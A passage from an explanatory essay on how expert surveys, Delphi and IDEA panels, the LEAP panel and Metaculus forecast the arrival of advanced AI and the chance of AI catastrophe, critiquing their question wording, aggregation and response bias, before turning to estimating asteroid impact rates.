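The groups nearly agree on when HLMI will arrive, but they disagree sharply about what will happen afterwards. Participants in the AGI conferences supplied 42% of the answers, so their views strongly affect the bottom row. They had met Müller and Bostrom, who organised or hosted the meetings, and this is probably why 65% of them replied, compared with only 10% of the Greek association.

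Self-selection is hard to avoid in any group that forms around a belief. Someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away is less likely to attend a conference about it or make a career in AI safety, so a poll of either group partly reflects who joins. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the organisers of a Harvard event asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. Few people who consider the danger imaginary would attend such an event, but self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later.

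AI Impacts avoids judging who counts as an expert by writing to every author it can reach who published in selected leading venues in the relevant year. It used two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and has used five conferences and one journal since 2023. For the December 2024 round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

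This sample has its own biases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented in such surveys, which would make the dates too early. But researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts probably reaches too few of them. If they share their employers' optimism, having too few of them may make the dates too late. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate forecasting project, the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do.

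### Asking for a year or for a probability

There are two ways to ask when a machine will arrive. In the fixed-probability version, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance to reach given levels, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-year version, they estimate the chance that the machine will arrive by given dates. For example, AI Impacts asks for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 10, 20 and 40 years.

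Researchers' forecasts depend on whether they are asked for a date or a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts assigned the two versions of the question at random. Respondents who supplied dates gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who supplied probabilities gave it an even chance within 34. A person with a settled view should give the same forecast in both versions. If she thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years, she should answer "20 years" to one and "50%" to the other. In earlier rounds of the survey, forecasts were also later when the question fixed the year and asked for a probability.

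Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability version. If their respondents were affected in the same way, the fixed-year version would have given a date well after 2040. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they use both and give them equal weight. That is reasonable, but the 2047 date therefore combines two quite different forecasts. Even the slower version gives 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years the two versions together gave in 2022, so the difference between versions doesn't explain the drop since then.

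### Turning many answers into one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, such as 10% after 8 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 40. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, using a standard family called the gamma distribution. The chance that the machine exists after t years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

Here k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it in time, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance 100%. When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model used earlier for asteroids. When k is above 1, the annual chance starts near zero and rises, which suits a technology better. A curve with k = 3 and θ = 7.5 years fits the three points in the example almost exactly. It gives a chance of about 76% after 30 years, a period the respondent wasn't asked about.

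AI Impacts then averages all the curves, year by year. If three people's curves are at 95%, 50% and 5% in 2047, the combined curve is at 50%. Müller and Bostrom more simply took the median of the dates people gave for each probability. A few extreme answers make little difference to a median. Their median date for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 but none before 2012.

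The averaging limits how much a reader can learn from a single date. Suppose half the researchers are certain that the machines will arrive by 2030 and the other half are certain they won't arrive before 2130. The combined curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and stays there for a century, so "50% by 2030" is correct but badly misleading. Real curves are less extreme, but where one rises slowly, a small change of opinion can move the 50% date by decades. This may partly explain why the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

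AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* therefore recommends quoting two points on the curve. It pools the earlier answers on tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

For a 70-year horizon, the curve fitting matters even more than the averaging. In 2023, the people who answered the fixed-year version gave no estimate for any date after 2063, so any figure for them in 2096 is an extrapolation that depends on the curve's shape. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so using one also assumes that they all think HLMI will arrive eventually. But in Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year in which the chance would reach 90%.

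### The chance of superintelligence by 2096

Müller and Bostrom didn't ask for the date of superintelligence. They asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to say how likely it was that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 2 years or 30 years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Combining the 30-year answer with the 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 gives

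0.50 × 0.75 = 0.375,

or roughly 37% by 2070. The figure is a minimum if the two medians are taken at face value, because superintelligence could also arrive by 2070 if HLMI came after 2040 and the next step took less than 30 years.

Extending this estimate to 2096 requires the chance of HLMI by 2066. The median answers were a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075. If the chance rises evenly between those dates, it is about 80% by 2066. Multiplying that by the 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI gives 60%. Using the mean answer of 62% instead of 75% gives about 49%. The result also varies about twofold between groups, from 41% using the most-cited authors' medians to at least 81% using those from the AGI conferences.

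Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. For example, one expert might give HLMI by 2040 a 90% chance and the further step to superintelligence a 10% chance, while a second gives 50% and 75%, and a third 10% and 90%. The medians are 50% and 75%, which multiply to 37.5%. But the experts' own products are 9%, 37.5% and 9%, so the median expert puts the chance of both steps at only 9%. If the people who expect HLMI early also expect superintelligence to follow quickly, this distortion is smaller, though the average of the experts' products then tends to exceed the product of the averages. An accurate calculation would multiply each person's answers before combining them across experts.

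Another difficulty is that the 75% estimate is conditional only on HLMI arriving at some time. An expert might expect the next step to be slow if HLMI arrived in 2035 and fast if it arrived in 2065, when computers might be far more powerful, but a single answer can't express both expectations.

In the December 2024 survey, the chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2042, and the chance of full automation reaches 50% in 2098. By 2096, the chance is therefore above 50% for HLMI and just under 50% for full automation. The pooled forecast from earlier answers gives a chance of a little over 70% by 2096, if the chance rises evenly between 2048 and 2103. All these figures are for machines overtaking people by any margin, so they are not forecasts for superintelligence.

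AI Impacts' best available figure for the step from HLMI to superintelligence comes from a 2023 question on whether AI would be "vastly better than humans" after HLMI. The median answer was 10% within 2 years and 60% within 30, according to the paper's table (the text gives 20 years). Multiplying that 60% by the latest 50% estimate for HLMI gives a 30% chance by 2072 and a higher one by 2096. Doing the same with full automation, which has less than a 50% chance by 2066, gives less than 30% by 2096. Both calculations share the weaknesses of the one above and also combine answers from different years.

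All the HLMI forecasts assume that science continues without major disruption. A rater who compares one of them with the chance of nuclear war is therefore using a forecast that assumes no such war occurs. The unconditional probability of HLMI would presumably be somewhat lower.

A more recent poll did ask directly when superintelligence will arrive. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews used a definition of superintelligence close to Bostrom's. Of the respondents, 5.9% said superintelligence already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. A larger share, 22.3%, said AGI already exists.

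Those percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A researcher who ticks "six to ten years" hasn't said whether she is 40% or 95% sure. The category "more than 25 years" also includes both 2055 and 2300, so the answers can't be used to estimate the chance of superintelligence by 2096. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

This is probably the survey behind a report of 7 November. Sandle (2026) wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Playtech reports that nearly four in ten wanted to slow it, which is consistent with Sandle's figure if more than a tenth wanted to stop it.

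### Extinction and loss of control

AI Impacts asks separately about harm. In 2023 it gave each respondent one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What the respondent estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Distance between quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
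| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

A quarter of respondents gave answers at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter gave answers at or above the upper one. In the top row, the lower quartile must lie between 0% and 5%, so the upper one must lie between 19% and 24%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers in that row ran from 0% to 70%. Language models given the same question agreed far more closely, with the middle 90% of their answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right, since models trained on much the same writing may repeat what it contains.

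The second row shows the same kind of inconsistency as the dates. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each version of the question, and the narrower wording may have brought a vivid story to mind.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% overstates the difference in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10%, and the median jumps from 5% to 10% once that share passes half. The same seems to have happened over time. By December 2024, the median for the general question had risen to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and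 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1% and 25% for that round.

The question covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of human power that leaves people alive, so a headline such as "researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" misdescribes it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* acknowledges that nobody knows how respondents divide their estimates between the two, and that the share for literal extinction may be low. The question also doesn't mention superintelligence, so a respondent could have in mind an engineered virus made with the help of a much weaker system.

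Another question does assume that HLMI exists. Respondents divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. In 2023, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% and the mean 9%. The mean is lower than in any of the three questions above, although one would expect the chance of catastrophe to be higher once HLMI is assumed. Perhaps people give each outcome less when they must divide 100% and can see the good outcomes beside the bad ones. This answer suits a rater who wants the conditional probability in the formula P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival), but another layout might have produced a different one.

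AI Impacts also asks how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. In the 2024 round, 83% of respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may be concerned about a scenario because they think it likely, disastrous or both, and that readers can't tell which from the answers. A magazine's single rating for a threat has the same defect.

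### The researchers who didn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted didn't take its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would exaggerate the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view.

AI Impacts replies that the response rate is ordinary. A review of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but about 10% is typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a good reply to the charge of carelessness, but a low response rate can still bias the results, however common it is.

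AI Impacts' other replies are stronger. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no obvious reason to expect questions about extinction. AI Impacts also paid respondents and sent many reminders, which should attract people with little interest in the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people left after seeing the questions. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% even if the missing 5% were the least worried people of all and another 5% of the least worried had skipped the later extinction question.

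Such a calculation cannot rule out bias from researchers who never opened the survey, because there are so many of them that if they all thought the danger was zero, the median researcher would too. The best indirect evidence against bias is that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part because of a passion for the subject. Only 10.3% of all respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs, so a small group of worried activists does not appear to have produced the result.

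Some response bias remains, part of it in the opposite direction. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to reply. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, so a representative sample might have produced earlier dates and more worry. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. These checks apply to the 2023 survey. The response rate has since fallen to 10%, which leaves more room for bias.

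### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

A researcher who can build a language model may have no special ability to predict what such models will do in 2096. Grace and colleagues concede this, noting that experts in other fields have often forecast badly and that their own respondents' answers differ so much that most must be far from the truth. Averaging many poor guesses can still produce a good estimate if the errors cancel out, as they may when people guess the weight of an ox, but it doesn't remove errors that everyone shares. The effect of wording shows that some errors here are shared. If changing the question doubles the estimated time to an even chance, surveying more people wouldn't show which version is right.

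The most worrying evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the risk of extinction from AI. Graduates who saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower than graduates asked in the ordinary way. If AI researchers behaved similarly, a median of 5% could fall to a level comparable to the odds for a giant asteroid.

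AI Impacts doubts that they would. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or more, and it is hard to believe that all of them were trying to express a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other small risks, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good reasons to doubt that 5% means one in a million, but they are less useful for choosing between 5% and 1%. AI Impacts has not tried the lightning version on its own respondents.

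AI Impacts says that its forecasts are rough estimates and that governments shouldn't act on the exact figures. It defends surveying researchers on the grounds that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also show that many AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, a finding that doesn't depend on their skill at forecasting.

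## Delphi studies, expert panels and forecasting sites

A survey such as AI Impacts' records only each researcher's first answer. Respondents who misread the question never find out, and an answer backed by an excellent argument counts no more than a guess. Organisers can do better by showing experts each other's reasons, asking the same people again later, or scoring them on questions whose answers can be checked.

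### A Delphi study, step by step

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as a way to consult experts without seating them around a table, where the most senior or most stubborn person tends to win. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and revise. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the method for a large study of AI risks, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, describe in enough detail to follow:

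1. The organisers chose the risks, the time limit and the answer scale. Six testers then worked through the survey while thinking aloud, and their comments led the organisers to raise one threshold tenfold.
2. In September 2025, each expert answered privately and could add reasons.
3. The organisers removed the names and sent everyone charts of the answers along with the written comments.
4. In October, the experts saw their own earlier answers already filled in and could keep or change them.
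5. In November, the organisers repeated the exercise with the October results.
6. They averaged the final answers.

The main advantage of a Delphi study is that experts can correct misunderstandings. Suppose one expert takes "catastrophe" to mean extinction and answers 1%, while another has noticed that a $100 billion loss counts and answers 30%. In an ordinary survey, their answers would look like a deep disagreement about AI. In a Delphi study, the first expert can read the second's comment, check the definition and change her answer.

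Agreement at the end of a Delphi study doesn't show that the experts are right, however. People may move towards the average because it is the average, and those who disagree most may tire and leave. In the MIT study, 214 of 272 experts completed all three rounds. How organisers present the comments can also influence the answers. For example, the MIT team placed an AI-generated summary above the experts' comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals. The summary reported that "skepticism dominates" about ordinary safety measures. An expert in a hurry may well have read only the summary and not the dozen comments below it.

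Discussion doesn't always bring estimates closer together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI spent weeks discussing it. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. After so much discussion, a misread question is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

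### Talking it over: the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi study, experts exchange written comments. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a conversation. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. A facilitator then shows them everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion, in which they compare evidence, settle what the words mean and argue for estimates that may not be their own. They don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the facilitator averages these.

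In IDEA, experts estimate an unknown quantity by giving the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. They give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Since experts choose their own levels of confidence, the facilitator must adjust the ranges before comparing them. For example, an expert might think a machine will need between 10 and 30 years, guess 20, and be 70% confident in the range. To turn this into a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each extreme by 90/70, which gives roughly 7 to 33 years.

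For a forecast about superintelligence, discussion among the experts may be more useful than averaging their estimates, because experts who have to say whether they mean a machine slightly or vastly better than people will at least end up answering the same question.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Delphi and IDEA studies usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by how well they answer test questions whose answers are known to the organisers but not to the experts.

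For each quantity, the expert gives three values: one she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance, and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect the true values to fall into the bands 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Cooke's calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from that:

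C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in band i, and sᵢ is the actual share. χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for comparing counts in four categories. C is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones:

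I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that each band takes up. The expert's weight is proportional to C × I, and it is zero if C falls below a cut-off.

This example uses three invented experts, Ana, Ben and Clara, and a cut-off of 0.05. For simplicity, each expert's ranges are always in the middle of the plausible values.

| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration, C | Width of 90% range, as a share of plausible values | Information, I | Final weight |
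|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 60% | 0.23 | 73% |
| Ben | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 30% | 0.79 | 27% |
| Clara | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 10% | 1.76 | 0% |

Clara sounds the most knowledgeable, since her ranges are the narrowest, but half of the true values fell outside them. Now suppose the three also forecast when superintelligence will arrive, and their answers imply chances of 40%, 70% and 95% by 2096. A plain average gives 68%. Cooke's weights give

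0.73 × 40% + 0.27 × 70% ≈ 48%.

Twenty questions are a rather small test of calibration. If two of Ben's six misses had fallen inside his ranges, one at each end, his calibration score would have been 0.62, his weight 69%, and the combined forecast 61%. Two answers to unrelated questions would have changed the estimated chance of superintelligence by 13 percentage points.

The choice of test questions matters even more. Organisers can test volcanologists on past eruptions, which requires much the same knowledge as forecasting future ones. For superintelligence, they can only ask about related matters, such as next year's benchmark scores, and nobody knows whether people who predict those well can also predict events decades away.

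### The MIT study and its threshold

In the MIT study, Saeri's team asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons, over the five years to September 2030. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

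On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, those three estimates fell to 12%, 12% and 11%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of these measures brief, and concede that different experts may have imagined different policies.

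Those figures are less startling given how broadly "catastrophic" was defined. A risk reached that level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011 each cost more than $100 billion and killed far fewer than a million people. The infrastructure column gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophe. Taken literally, that includes the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal for several hours in April 2025. The same top level includes an existential threat to humanity.

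The threshold for financial losses was originally $10 billion. The organisers raised it because some AI-related harms already exceed that amount every year, but they left the level below at $100 million to $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. They also acknowledge that the different types of harm at the same level may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

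The trade publication IDM reported the results under the headline *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) and wrote of a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. IDM gave the definition, but a reader who remembers only "catastrophe" will probably picture the million deaths. We can't tell from the study how much of the 21.5% refers to deaths, because each expert gave one figure for all types of harm.

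The 18 risks also can't be added together. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily, so one disaster could count under several headings. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, fits at least two. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not assess the joint probability. The averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than 21.5%, the largest figure for a single risk.

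The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only the risks they work on, which are presumably the ones that concern them most. Saeri's team also points out that the panelists were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting.

None of the 24 risks is "superintelligence". The nearest is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. Pragmatic measures lowered its estimated chance of catastrophe by 8 points, from about 17% to 9%. But a system far short of superintelligence could cause $100 billion of damage by pursuing such goals. The five-year estimates are also hard to extend to 70 years. At a constant rate, a 21.5% chance in five years would become 97% in 70, but the danger from a technology changing this fast is unlikely to stay constant.

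### A panel that answers every month

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, who receive a new set of questions each month. In the early surveys, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each set. Superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of them earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

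The panelists stay largely the same, so the organisers can separate changes in opinion from changes in who answers. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

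That survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

"AGI by 2050" is therefore conditional, and removing the condition changes the date. Multiplying by 80% gives

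- by 2039: 0.80 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 75% = 60%

If the chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it passes 50% in about 2057. By 2096 it lies somewhere between 60% and 80%, probably near the top. (These are products of medians, with the weakness described earlier: the two medians may belong to different people.)

That 60–80% is the chance of AGI, not superintelligence. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a machine would be better than nine lawyers in ten at nearly everything lawyers do, but could still be worse than the best lawyer. It need not be able to do physical work. A footnote in the same account sets a higher standard, top human performance on the vast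 majority of non-physical tasks, but even that does not require the machine to greatly exceed the best people.

A later LEAP survey, run from 19 May to 10 June, gives a less dramatic picture than the MIT study. LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers under slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

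| Catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, and this high threshold explains much of the gap between these figures and the MIT study's 10–20%. A LEAP question with a much lower threshold allows a closer comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage and, if so, a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031. That works out to about a 16% chance by 2031, still below the 21.5% that the MIT experts gave to dangerous capabilities alone by 2030. The MIT experts could also count gradual losses and damage to democracy and privacy, and they may have been more worried as well.

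### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

Combining the table's two columns into one overall chance of catastrophe requires the probabilities of slow and rapid progress, which LEAP appeared to provide. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the chance of catastrophe by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance is about 4% to 8%.

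But LEAP hadn't asked for those chances. It had asked what *percentage of LEAP panelists* would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how much this can matter. Imagine an expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, that the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really were rapid, and that it would mistakenly choose it with 20% probability otherwise. Her forecast of the panel's choice should be

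0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%.

The same assumptions are more alarming when applied in reverse, because an expert who forecasts 23% for the panel's choice would believe that rapid progress itself has only about a 4% chance. Asking for a percentage of panelists is also ambiguous, since "25%" could come from someone who is sure a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", or from someone who sees a one in four chance that everyone will.

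Nobody knows how many panelists noticed what the question asked. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted that he hadn't. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after the criticism but defended the format, arguing that a forecast of the panel's answer can be scored in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". It also said, fairly, that one question didn't affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but wanted LEAP to ask directly for the chance of rapid progress as well. That would have been the better design, because a score is of little use if nobody can tell which belief it measures.

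Yarrow Bouchard, who had spotted the original mistake, also objected to how the scenarios were described. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. A panelist who expects less progress than that has no scenario to choose, and reading three impressive scenarios may make the middle one seem moderate.

The AGI question has a milder form of the same problem, because it too concerns what panelists will agree on. An expert who trusts the panel as little as the one in titotal's example would need to put the chance of AGI itself at about 86% to forecast an 80% chance of agreement. The question also covers what most panelists will say before 2100, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project, so respondents presumably imagined a similar panel continuing.

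### Metaculus and the moving date of general AI

Metaculus lets anyone forecast, read other people's arguments and change an answer at any time. When a question resolves, the site scores the forecasts under a rule that gives forecasters the best expected score if they state what they believe. Under the simplest such rule, the penalty is the squared error. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90%, she expects 0.25. This incentive is distant for a question that may stay open for decades, because forecasters aren't scored until it resolves.

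The site has two long-running questions on general AI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. To count as "weakly general", a system must answer tricky questions about what pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and pass a text-based Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. For the stricter question, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, in which the judges actively try to expose it as a machine. It must also do well on exams and programming problems, and be able to assemble a complicated model car.

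The dates below are the community medians for two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The July 2026 figures come from the site's list of questions on 26 July.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| By February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
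| October 2025 | | June 2033 |
| March–April 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over the 19 months from December 2024 to July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 20 months later, so it was still two years away at the end. The date for the stricter definition moved more than three years later during 2025, then slightly earlier.

This may seem strange, since AI systems improved enormously over those months. One probable reason is that the question requires a single system to pass a particular set of tests, including a 1984 Atari game, and companies have little reason to work on that game just to settle a forecasting question. If so, the date partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests. Forecasts also vary widely. In October 2025, the middle half of those for general AI ranged from 2028 to 2045.

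Passing either set of tests requires much less than superintelligence, but Metaculus has also asked how many months will separate the first weakly general AI from the first superintelligent one, which it defines as a system at least as good as the best humans at any task people could do in 2021. This is closer to Bostrom's definition than anything in LEAP, though Bostrom's requires a system to greatly exceed the best humans.

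Adding the median gap between general AI and superintelligence to the median date for general AI usually gives too early a median date for superintelligence, because each step can exceed its median time by far more than it can fall short of it. Suppose each step has a constant annual rate of completion and an even chance of being finished within ten years. The medians add up to 20 years, but the chance that both steps are finished reaches 50% only after about 24 years.

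## Estimating natural hazards from records and physical models

Unlike forecasters of superintelligence, who collect opinions, researchers who estimate natural hazards start by counting things such as craters, asteroids, layers of volcanic ash and years without an extinction. None of these records is complete, so the researchers spend much of their effort working out what is missing.

### Asteroids: from a count to an annual rate

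The Earth preserves impact craters badly, which makes it hard to estimate the rate of impacts by counting them. According to *The depletion of the asteroid belt and the impact history* (2025), the craters geologists have studied cluster on the most stable parts of the continents and represent only about 6% of the planet's surface. Erosion and plate tectonics have erased the oldest. The Moon has kept far more, but many of its craters date from an early period when impacts were much more frequent, so dividing their number by the Moon's age would exaggerate the present danger.

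Astronomers do better by counting the asteroids that could hit us. The annual rate of impacts is then

λ = N × p,

where N is the number of near-Earth objects above a given size and p is the average chance that one of them hits the Earth in a year.

Telescopes miss objects that are small, dark or far away, so N is larger than the number in the catalogue. In *NEOMOD 3* (2024), Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues used more than 15,000 objects that one telescope survey detected between 2013 and 2022. They used simulated asteroids to work out how likely the survey was to detect an object of each brightness on each kind of orbit. Roughly speaking, if the survey would detect a quarter of the objects of some kind and it found 50, there are about 200. A small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one, so they used infrared measurements of 428 objects to convert brightness into size.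 They estimated that there are 830 ± 60 objects wider than a kilometre and 20,000 ± 2,000 wider than 140 metres.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, found p by brute force. Six undergraduates, working on a semester project with two advisers, generated five million simulated asteroids and followed them for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so

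p = 3 / (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year.

Multiplying this by their estimate of 22,800 objects wider than 140 metres gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ impacts a year, or one every 11,000 years. This rate is uncertain because it is based on only three hits. Two hits would have given 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, and four would have given 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. Two other recent studies estimate the rate at 4 × 10⁻⁵.

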